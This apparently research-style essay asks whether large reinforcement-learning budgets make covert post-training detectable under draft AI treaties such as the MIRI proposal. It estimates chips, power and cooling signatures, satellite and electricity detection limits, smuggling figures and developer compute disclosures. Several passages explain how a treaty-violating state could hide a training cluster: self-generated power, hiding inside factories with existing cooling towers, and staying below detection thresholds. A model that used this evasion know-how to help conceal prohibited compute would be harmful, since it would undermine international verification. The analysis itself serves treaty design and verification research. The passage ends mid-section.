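# Whether growing reinforcement learning compute will make covert post-training detectable again

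## Why secret post-training is a problem for AI treaties

Covert post-training is the secret further training of an existing AI model beyond what a treaty allows. No treaty that limits AI training is in force, but researchers have drafted several, which mostly work by capping the computation that anyone may put into a model. Such a cap works better for training a new frontier model, which takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that are hard to hide. It works less well when a state secretly improves a model it may lawfully keep, because that has taken too little computation to need a conspicuous building. Since 2025, though, some developers have reported using nearly as much computation for reinforcement learning, one form of post-training, as for the entire training stage before it. If good post-training now requires that much computation, a cheating state might once again need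 a site that outsiders can find.

### Two stages of training, and open weights

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set these in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in large text collections, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly each time to make the correct token more likely. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is not yet very good at following instructions or working through long problems.

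Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model examples of good answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a bug in a program. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. Software scores the rollouts, and the training program changes the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A released model that has already had some post-training also counts as a base model when it is the starting point for more.

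Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open weights, which anybody can download, run on their own chips and train further. The original developer cannot see what happens to the copies or recall them. A treaty written today would have to account for the open models already in circulation, and the ones it lets states keep and run are its permitted base models.

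Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 990 trillion of them per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, whatever chips supply it.

### The rules a violator would break

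The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published a complete draft treaty in November 2025. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It includes commentary on each article, which makes it a convenient running example. It limits compute rather than capability because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses.

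Article IV of the draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24, while smaller runs need no permission. The main text requires approval for runs in the middle range, but the commentary describes reporting without approval, so that point seems unsettled. A separate provision prohibits post-training above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the general limit. Article V requires any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can enter.

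The treaty defines post-training more broadly than an engineer would expect. Article II includes any run that follows a model's pretraining, as well as all training of an AI created before the treaty took effect. A state therefore can't avoid the post-training limit by relabelling a run. If it trained an old open model on another few trillion tokens of plain text, which engineers would call continued pretraining, the limit would still be 10^23 FLOP. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues justify the provision by pointing to the 50 to 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of which will have open weights by the time a treaty starts. They argue that nobody can stop people from using these open models, but that it is feasible to stop large modifications.

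Suppose a state that has signed the treaty holds a copy of DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The treaty cannot undo that training. The state now puts 200 undeclared H100s in an ordinary building and uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning, which takes about a month if the chips work with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed. The run uses five times the compute that the post-training limit allows, but only half the amount that would break the general ban on training. Without the separate post-training limit, the amount of training would be lawful, and the state's only offences would be evading monitoring and failing to declare the cluster. The draft also treats unauthorised development beyond the Article IV limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the legal consequences would be grave even if the model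 improved only modestly.

The two kinds of limit are meant to support each other, because a cluster small enough to stay undeclared should be too slow to complete a prohibited run. This holds for full-scale training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves). They give no time for the post-training limit, but on the same assumptions it would take 73 days to reach. A state could therefore break that limit within three months on hardware it need not declare. Article V forbids using small stocks of chips in this way, but inspectors would not be monitoring them. Memory is a practical obstacle for the largest open models, since 16 H100s hold only 1,280 gigabytes in total, too little to retrain every weight by the usual methods,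 but the draft does appear to leave a gap for smaller models.

A hidden cluster would leave traces besides its building. Staff may talk, and intelligence services may intercept messages or track purchases. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) observes that chips and data centres are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and it lists covert state projects with secret data centres among the threats that verification must address. The chance of detecting such a project therefore depends a good deal on the size of that footprint.

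### How other drafts treat post-training

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how AI treaties could be enforced, lists the thresholds in the MIRI draft alongside those in three other proposals from 2025: *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre), and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al.). Some of these thresholds are computing speeds, in FLOP per second. The H100-equivalents below are calculated from those speeds, at 990 trillion operations per second per H100.

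| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Rule on post-training | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | Banned above 10^23 FLOP | Monitored above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Licence for modifications that increase capability | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100-equivalents), ban above 10^19 (about 10,000) |
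| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | None listed | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100-equivalents), ban above 10^20 (about 100,000) |

Only the MIRI draft bans post-training above a numerical threshold. If a proposal caps only total training compute, its effect on post-training depends on whether further training of an existing model adds to the earlier total or starts from zero, which the tabulated thresholds do not settle. If it adds, a state under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP could still use 7 × 10^24 FLOP to post-train DeepSeek-V3, seventy times what the MIRI draft would allow. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would hardly limit post-training, and the main constraint would be the licence requirement at 10^25 FLOP.

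Miotti and colleagues instead require a licence for any modification that makes a model more capable, however little compute it uses. In principle, this covers the small runs that a FLOP limit misses. But it also means a state could commit a violation with a handful of chips, which satellite images and electricity records would not reveal. What inspectors need to be able to detect therefore depends on which treaty the state has signed. For example, using 5 × 10^22 FLOP of reinforcement learning on an open model is an unmonitored run under one regime, an unlicensed modification under another and perhaps no violation under a third.

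### The premise that post-training is cheap

These drafts took shape while post-training cost little compared with pretraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques for improving finished models and found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. Matching the improvement from most of the techniques through extra training alone would have taken more than five times the compute, and for some more than twenty times. These estimates rest on published benchmark results, not new experiments, and a gain on one benchmark need not carry over to another. Some of the techniques, such as better prompting, do not change the weights and would not count as training under the MIRI draft. Still, a developer could sometimes spend a hundredth of the original training cost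 on an improvement that would otherwise have required several times that original cost.

One per cent of DeepSeek-V3's training compute is 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could deliver in about three weeks. That is below the threshold at which the MIRI draft bans post-training, but within its monitored range. On the old premise, a typical covert post-training run would therefore break the monitoring rule but no other numerical limit, and discovering it would depend on an informer or luck.

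Verification researchers knew they were relying on pretraining to need a lot of compute. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) hoped that dangerous capabilities would have to arise first in pretraining, which is the easiest stage to monitor because it tends to need the most compute. But they did not expect this to last. They thought substantial danger would likely come from post-training or from running existing models, and that agreements might have to shift their focus to those activities.

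Reports since 2025 of reinforcement learning at close to pretraining scale cast doubt on whether post-training still takes little compute, at least for leading developers. Using that much compute could expose a violator. But developers presumably use it because it makes models more capable. If so, states have more reason to violate a treaty, and a permitted base model is more dangerous to leave in a state's hands than it was in 2023. Scher and colleagues list innovations that make much better use of fine-tuning compute among the major risks to their own agreement.

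### Three questions inside one

The idea that growing RL compute will "restore detectability" runs together three questions, and they can have different answers.

One question is whether the RL share, meaning reinforcement learning compute divided by pretraining compute for the same model, is rising. A developer who splits a budget evenly between the two stages has an RL share of 100 per cent, but would report 50 per cent if it divided by total training compute. Even when calculated correctly, the share does not measure the absolute amount of compute. For a small model pretrained with 10^22 FLOP, a share of 100 per cent is a week's work for 16 H100s. For a model pretrained with 10^27 FLOP, a share of 1 per cent is 10^25 FLOP, over three times the total compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

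Outside observers look for buildings, cooling equipment and electrical load, so their chance of finding a site depends on how many chips run at once. A violator can make a site harder to find by using fewer chips for longer. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that observers no longer find sites reliably below a detection limit of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. If DeepSeek-V3 were given as much reinforcement learning as it had pretraining, 3 × 10^24 FLOP, an undeclared cluster at the MIRI draft's cap of 16 H100s would need six years to do the work, on the draft's assumptions about chips and utilisation. The cap would then be a real constraint, but about 390 H100s could finish in 90 days. Utilisation would have to fall from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent before the same 90-day job required a site at the detection limit. With an RL share of 100 per cent, a violator on that schedule would therefore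 far exceed the treaty's cap, but the site would still be much smaller than observers can reliably find.

Finally, a violator may not need to spend as much compute as leading developers do. The size of the site inspectors are looking for depends on the violator's compute, so leading developers' budgets matter only if the violator has to match them. Those developers spend compute on finding out which methods work and on building a product that is good at nearly everything. A state could need less if it wants only one military or scientific skill, follows a published recipe, or uses distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

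Scher cites work by Barnett, who found that developers could have produced around half of the algorithmic innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, which Scher considers effectively undetectable. He adds that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to push the frontier need more compute and become easier to detect. These findings concern AI research in general, not reinforcement learning specifically. They suggest that a state trying to overtake the leading developers would have trouble using little enough compute to avoid detection, while a state applying a method that others have already proved might manage it.

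## How large a training run must be before its site can be found

Treaty drafts mostly set their limits in FLOP, which nobody outside a building can count. To compare these limits with what observers can see, an analyst has to convert a run's compute into a number of chips, then work out how small a site must be to pass for an ordinary building.

### From FLOP to chips

The number of chips a run needs is its total compute divided by the work one chip does while the run lasts:

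chips = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds)

The peak speed of an H100 is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, and 90 days contain about 7.8 million seconds. Utilisation is less certain. The MIRI draft assumes 50 per cent for training in general, but utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning (RL), largely because the chips generate rollouts one token at a time and spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI models, assumes 5 to 20 per cent for RL, a range whose midpoint is 12.5 per cent.

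At 12.5 per cent utilisation, one H100 performs 9.6 × 10^20 useful operations in 90 days. Dividing the size of a run by that figure gives the third column below. The other columns change one assumption at a time. The figures are calculated from the formula and cover only the run itself, not failed attempts or preliminary experiments.

| Compute of the run | H100s for 90 days at 5% | H100s for 90 days at 12.5% | H100s for 90 days at 20% | H100s for one year at 12.5% |
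|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 260 | 104 | 65 | 26 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2,600 | 1,040 | 650 | 260 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 26,000 | 10,400 | 6,500 | 2,600 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 260,000 | 104,000 | 65,000 | 26,000 |

In the central case, a training run of 10^23 FLOP needs 100 chips, and the number of chips grows in proportion to the compute. That number varies by a factor of four across Epoch AI's range for utilisation. A violator who can wait a year instead of 90 days needs only a quarter of the chips. Using 8-bit arithmetic, which the hardware runs twice as fast, would halve every figure in the table if utilisation stayed the same.

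Low utilisation makes a covert training run easier for inspectors to find, because the run needs more chips or more time. An RL run at 12.5 per cent utilisation needs four times as many chips as a pretraining run of equal size and length at 50 per cent. Sixteen undeclared H100s could reach the MIRI draft's post-training limit in 73 days at 50 per cent utilisation with 8-bit arithmetic, but an RL run at 12.5 per cent with 16-bit arithmetic would need about 19 months on the same chips. The loophole for very small clusters is therefore much less useful for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning, which can use the hardware more efficiently.

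Newer chips shrink the site further. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, converts chip counts to H100-equivalents at rates that imply one Nvidia B200, a successor to the H100, does the work of about 2.5 H100s. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would then take roughly 4,200 B200s. For detection, the saving in power matters more than the saving in chips. Nvidia rates an eight-chip B200 server at about 14.3 kilowatts and the H100 version at about 10.2, so a B200 cluster draws a little over half the power for the same work. A run that needs 10 megawatts (MW) on H100s would need about 6 MW on B200s. H100-equivalents are a convenient unit for a treaty, but detection by heat and electricity depends on megawatts, so each generation of chips allows more training below the same detection limit.

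### What gives a 10 MW site away

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip becomes heat, which cooling equipment has to carry outdoors. Koopmanschap and Barten base much of their detection limit on how that equipment looks from above.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has to shed about 10 MW of heat. Its operator would normally install a large water-cooled chiller plant or an array of cooling towers, which stand on the ground and are taller than the small units on office roofs. Such equipment makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The chips need only about 2,000 square metres of space. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. An array of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore unusual enough that a satellite analyst can pick it out.

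A 1 MW site, a tenth of that size, does not look unusual. It can use air-cooled chillers, the same long, flat boxes that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have on a roof or a concrete pad. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container, and its visible parts resemble the air conditioning on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

| Size of site | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Other buildings with similar equipment | RL compute in 90 days at 12.5% |
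|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Ordinary shops and offices | About 10^23 FLOP |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | About 10^24 FLOP |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling-tower arrays or large chiller plants | Mostly very large buildings | About 10^25 FLOP |

Electricity records are another way to find the same sites. A training cluster draws nearly constant power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But many other customers also draw constant power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in 2023, which is probably an undercount. The list would also include smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has 137 known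 cryptocurrency mines. An inspectorate could work through a list of that length. If the threshold is lowered to 0.1 MW, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres, and millions of other customers have loads of that size.

The smallest site that observers can find depends partly on how many buildings they have the staff to check. A 1,000-chip site is clearly visible in satellite images, but it looks the same as thousands of other buildings. A tip that narrowed the search to one town would make even a small site much easier to find. Combining methods also helps, since a building that looks normal from above may still use far too much electricity for its apparent purpose.

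The other physical methods add less. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they capture the same exteriors and need access to the airspace of a state that has every reason to refuse it. Intercepting network traffic is of little use because the enormous amounts of data that training chips exchange stay inside the building, and the operator can disconnect the cluster from the internet. Seismic and acoustic sensors can detect the vibration of compressors and fans, even underground, but they must be placed near the site, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country.

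### How firm the limit is

The 10 MW figure comes from one open-source project, a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

The four misses suggest that the classifier fails at 3.2 MW and below, but they are weak evidence for a boundary. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real boundary could lie anywhere in that range. If it were just above 3.2 MW, the classifier could detect a site of about 3,300 H100s, and therefore a 90-day RL run of slightly more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Cooling towers start to pay off at 5 to 10 MW, which suggests a boundary in the upper part of the range, but this is evidence about what builders usually do, not what a camera can resolve. A high success rate on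 known data centres also doesn't measure how often the classifier flags other buildings. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, it would produce a thousand false leads in a country with a million commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten write that a single study is enough to show that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but not to establish how small a detectable site could be. More effort might reveal smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have methods that do not appear in open research. How good those methods are is unknown. The Institute for Progress, in *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's cooperation, which suggests that it considers the existing ones insufficient.

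The limit also errs in the other direction, because it describes sites that nobody has tried to hide, and a state that breaks a treaty would presumably try to hide its site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They describe concealment as under-investigated, and they reached their conclusion by reasoning about the methods, not by testing them against a hidden site.

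The reasoning is still fairly persuasive, because there is an obvious way to hide each signature. A site that generates its own power never appears in a utility's records. Cooling towers reveal a site mainly because the building beside them is too small to need them, so a state could install the cluster in part of a large factory that already has towers. It could also use dozens of ordinary air-cooled units instead of the towers a commercial operator would choose to save money. The last two methods are inferences from the building statistics, and both sacrifice some efficiency or convenience. But a higher cooling bill is unlikely to deter a government willing to violate a treaty over superintelligence.

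The smallest training run whose site can be found is somewhere between 3 × 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. The lower figure applies if the classifier's true limit is as low as its data allow, and the higher if the violator is good at concealment. Both assume H100s running at 12.5 per cent utilisation for 90 days. The usual estimate of 10^25 FLOP falls within this roughly thirtyfold range.

### People and documents

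Satellites and electricity meters are useless for finding sites below a certain size. One unhappy engineer can expose a cluster of any size, but human sources become scarcer as sites shrink, because a small site employs fewer people, needs fewer permits and attracts less local attention.

Documents can reveal sites well below the satellite limit when the builders are not being careful. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a Bloomberg investigation that found plans for 39 data centres in the Chinese regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. Their developers expected to use more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, which American rules have kept off the Chinese market since 2022. That total would supply at most 11 sites with 10,000 chips each, so most of the 39 must have been smaller. Bloomberg could find the plans because commercial data centres leave project documents. A secret state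 programme would not leave the same paperwork, so the case is weaker evidence about builders determined to hide their sites.

Trade records can reveal even smaller numbers of chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, which would buy about 430 chips, or about nine per shipment, at the MIRI draft's price of roughly $31,000 per H100-equivalent. A cluster of 430 H100s could complete an RL run of 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, which is four times the draft's post-training limit.

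However, C4ADS published its findings in September 2026, at least eight months after the last of these shipments and more than two and a half years after the first. A covert run lasts a few months, after which the state has improved weights that it can copy and store anywhere. Evidence that arrives a year later may support sanctions, but it can't undo the training. Trade records are therefore most useful before a run starts, when they can show that somebody has acquired chips without declaring them.

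### Counting chips instead of finding buildings

This suggests a different way to enforce a treaty. If inspectors know how many chips exist and can locate nearly all of them, they can tell that some are missing without finding where they went.

Tracking looks workable for new chips but hard for those already in circulation. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and could halt production if that failed. Once such tracking worked, a state's hidden stock could no longer grow, and inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the treaty began.

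Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them, but not necessarily to a location. A catalogue of the largest data centres accounted for only 15 per cent of the total, though its compilers had not tried to include smaller sites. Of the 4.5 million chips without an identified owner, 1.12 million were in the Chinese total and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown holders. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million and leave around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster.

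That ceiling is very high. If each of the million chips were equal to an H100, a single cluster containing them all could do almost 10^27 FLOP of reinforcement learning in 90 days, ten thousand times the MIRI draft's limit on post-training. No one suggests that such a cluster exists, but the figure shows how large a gap public accounts leave. A violator who wants 100 or 1,000 chips would need at most 0.1% of the million.

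### What smuggling reveals about missing chips

The United States has tried since 2022 to keep advanced AI chips out of China, and its export controls are a practical test of chip accounting. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median figure would be about a third of all AI compute in China and 3 per cent of the world's.

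The estimate uses two separate calculations. The first starts from cases in which chips were diverted from the legal supply chain. Court documents and press investigations describe cases totaling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this figure to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and raises it to account for undiscovered smuggling. The second calculation starts from the black market inside China and multiplies the number of sellers that reporters have found by the number of chips each might sell in a year. The two totals should roughly agree, because smugglers have to both divert and resell nearly every chip. The medians are fairly close, at 530,000 and 700,000.

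The agreement is only limited reassurance, because both intervals are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap. The most uncertain input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's guess is that this is most likely about a quarter but could be anything from 10 to 80 per cent, and it is reasonably based in part on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. An earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), an American think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at around 140,000, and possibly anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI estimates 169,000 for the same year, but it borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the two estimates are not independent.

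Accounting can show that chips are missing without showing where they are. American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-based servers through a front company. Epoch AI counts this as about 141,000 H100-equivalents, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Comparing the two figures revealed a gap of about 50,000 chips, five times the number at the satellite detection limit. The comparison could not show where those chips were, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

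These estimates count smuggled chips, not chips in secret government clusters. Many smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, and satellite images can show these buildings but not whose chips are inside. The Chinese authorities may know where most of the chips are, since reselling them is legal in China, and a treaty would require the authorities to declare them. The estimates do show that analysts who work from court documents and press reports can't determine to within a factor of five how many smuggled chips have reached China. A state preparing to cheat could hold back 10,000 chips, which is 1.5 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate, and 100 chips would be too few to change the rounded figure.

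### How many chips a determined state could hide

Smugglers try to make money and evade customs, whereas a state about to sign a treaty would have a different aim and more resources. The most direct estimate of what such a state could achieve comes from *Plan A*, a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project about how the United States and China might agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its supplement on covert AI projects estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting one year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation.

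*Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the optimistic side of the same estimate, that inspectors could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most chips are in data centres so large that they use the output of entire power plants, and inspectors could trace many of the others through Nvidia's and TSMC's sales records.

An inventory that accounts for 98.5 per cent of chips can still miss enough of them for a large training run. Applied to today's 20.2 million chips, the supplement's range comes to between 20,000 and 280,000 hidden chips. If these were H100s in one place, the low figure would allow an RL run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and the high one would allow 2.7 × 10^26. The scenario's deal comes later, when the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the same percentages would mean 200,000 to 2.8 million. If the percentage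 error stays constant, the number of hidden chips grows with the world's stock, while a treaty's FLOP threshold stays fixed.

The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its part competently. It also uses a demanding standard of proof. Weaker evidence might be enough to justify an inspection or a diplomatic challenge, so the amount a state could hide without arousing any suspicion should be smaller than the estimate. Larsen (2026), one of the scenario's authors, wrote the day after its release that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that further work could improve the analysis considerably.

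A small cluster of 100 chips is 0.0005 per cent of the present stock. To notice that it was missing, inspectors would need records about 200 times as accurate as the most favourable end of the forecasters' range.

### The gap between the limit and the visible site

The MIRI draft bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, which takes about 100 H100s for 90 days. Outsiders can reliably find a site once it has about 10,000 H100s, enough for 10^25 FLOP in the same time. A state could therefore exceed the limit by up to a factor of 100 and still use a site that looks like a supermarket or, towards the upper end, a mid-sized data centre that satellites tend to miss.

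The factor of one hundred depends on the assumptions, but a gap remains even under those that suit inspectors best. With utilisation of only 5 per cent, a 90-day deadline, H100 chips and a detection limit of 3.2 MW, the violator's site would become detectable at about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, still twelve times the ban's threshold. With 20 per cent utilisation, a full year, B200 chips and the original 10 MW limit, it would become detectable at roughly 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times the threshold, even if the violator made no attempt to conceal it.

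Some of the other draft treaties set their first numerical threshold at 10^25 FLOP, which would roughly match the size at which a training run's site can be found. Under the MIRI draft, the site of an illegal run would have to be that large only if an effective covert run needed about a hundred times the compute the draft permits. Some leading developers may already use that much compute for reinforcement learning, and their own disclosures are the best place to check.

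## What developers have disclosed about reinforcement learning compute

Leading developers seldom publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning. When they mention it, they usually give a ratio, such as ten times the previous model's compute or some percentage of pretraining compute. A ratio helps an inspector only if somebody knows the baseline figure. DeepSeek has published that figure for one of its models. The coding company Cursor has trained an open model whose pretraining compute outsiders can roughly calculate. Analysts have to guess the baseline for OpenAI and xAI.

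### OpenAI: ten times an unknown amount

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which learn through RL to work through a problem at length before answering. When it launched o3 in April 2025, four months after o1, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude" in training compute. The passage is about RL but gives no baseline or unit. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches o3 and o4-mini AI models that think with images*, two OpenAI researchers told reporters that the new models had received over ten times the training compute of previous versions. That remark is no more precise, and on its own it could refer to total training compute.

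OpenAI also showed a chart that plotted the models' scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against compute, but the presenters did not explain the compute axis. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, an analysis from May 2025, argues that the axis almost certainly shows RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25 per cent. A model with so little total training would probably have done very badly on AIME, so the axis must exclude pretraining. This argument is good enough to make the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 fairly certain.

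The amount of RL compute used for o1 is still undisclosed, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of its earlier chart for that model. Epoch AI uses DeepSeek-R1 as a stand-in, since it scored about as well as o1 and its RL took an estimated 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If o1 took the same amount, o3 took 6 × 10^24 FLOP. But o1 was probably a larger model, which would make each rollout take more compute, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how efficiently the company trained it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) still describes RL as a small fraction of the total training cost at the time of o1 and o3.

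Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL. He said that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were rushing to spend hundreds of millions and then billions. Epoch AI calculates that hundreds of millions of dollars would buy more than 10^26 FLOP at the price of DeepSeek-V3's training, which was about $6 million for 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Amodei knew Anthropic's spending and was presumably guessing at other companies'. It is also unclear whether the $0.1 million and $1 million figures referred to real models or were just examples.

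### xAI: reinforcement learning at pretraining scale

Elon Musk's company xAI made the boldest claim in July 2025, when it described RL "at pretraining scale" in *Grok 4* (2025), run on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. The most natural reading is that RL used about as much compute as pretraining, but xAI gave no FLOP or GPU-hours for either stage. The phrase could also refer to the size of the cluster. If xAI had used the same number of chips for RL as for pretraining, but for a third of the time, the phrase would still fit, and RL would have used at most a third as much compute as pretraining.

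xAI added that the run used over ten times more compute than before, and that better infrastructure and algorithms had made training six times more efficient. These are probably separate improvements. If xAI had counted the efficiency gain as extra compute, though, the physical increase could have been as small as 1.7-fold.

At the launch event, xAI made stronger claims without providing better evidence. R&D World quotes Musk as saying Grok 4 had received 100 times more training than Grok 2. It also reports that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, said the cluster provided ten times more RL compute than any rival model had used. Ba is very unlikely to have known this, since xAI's rivals had not published their figures.

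The size of the cluster limits how much compute the RL run could have used. xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025 and Grok 4 on 9 July, 142 days later. If the run started after Grok 3's release and occupied 200,000 H100s the whole time, it could have used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 12.5 per cent utilisation, with a range of 1.2 × 10^26 at 5 per cent to 4.9 × 10^26 at 20 per cent. Epoch AI put the largest training runs of the period at above 10^26 FLOP in total. At 12.5 per cent utilisation, the full cluster could have reached 10^26 FLOP in about 47 days of RL. The claim is therefore physically possible, even taken literally, but xAI would have had to devote much of its main cluster to one run for weeks or months.

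### DeepSeek: GPU-hours and a percentage

DeepSeek has published the most usable figures. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.66 million GPU-hours, or 180,000 per trillion tokens. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours, and post-training took only 5,000, or 0.2 per cent of the pretraining total.

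The 5,000 GPU hours reported for V3's post-training are far too few to include training the R1-series model whose reasoning ability DeepSeek distilled into V3 during that stage. R1's RL is thought to have taken 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which would need about 530,000 GPU hours at the speed of V3's pretraining.

Roughly a year later, DeepSeek reported that the post-training compute budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 was above 10 per cent of the compute used for pretraining. V3.2 descends from V3, and if the pretraining figure is that of the original V3 run, the budget was more than 266,000 GPU-hours, over 50 times what V3's post-training took. DeepSeek gave a number, which OpenAI and xAI have not, but it is only a lower limit and covers all post-training rather than RL alone.

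DeepSeek's "above 10 per cent" figure is weaker evidence of growth than the jump from 0.2 per cent suggests. R1's RL compute is already estimated at about 20 per cent of V3's pretraining compute, so DeepSeek may have reached its 2025 level of RL with R1 in January and stayed near it. Because the figure has no upper limit, it is unclear whether RL compute grew after R1.

The compute needed for reinforcement learning depends on the base model. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the larger of the company's two new models, V4-Pro, activates 49 billion parameters per token, compared with 37 billion in V3, and that the smaller, V4-Flash, activates 13 billion. Compute per token is roughly proportional to active parameters, so the same number of rollouts at the same length would take about a third more compute on V4-Pro than on V3, and about a third as much on V4-Flash as on V3. A violator could use a much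 smaller site by choosing V4-Flash, if that model were good enough for its purpose.

### Cursor: more training than the base model had

Cursor's Composer models are the nearest lawful equivalent to covert post-training. Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI, took an open model that another developer had pretrained and post-trained it to specialize in one job.

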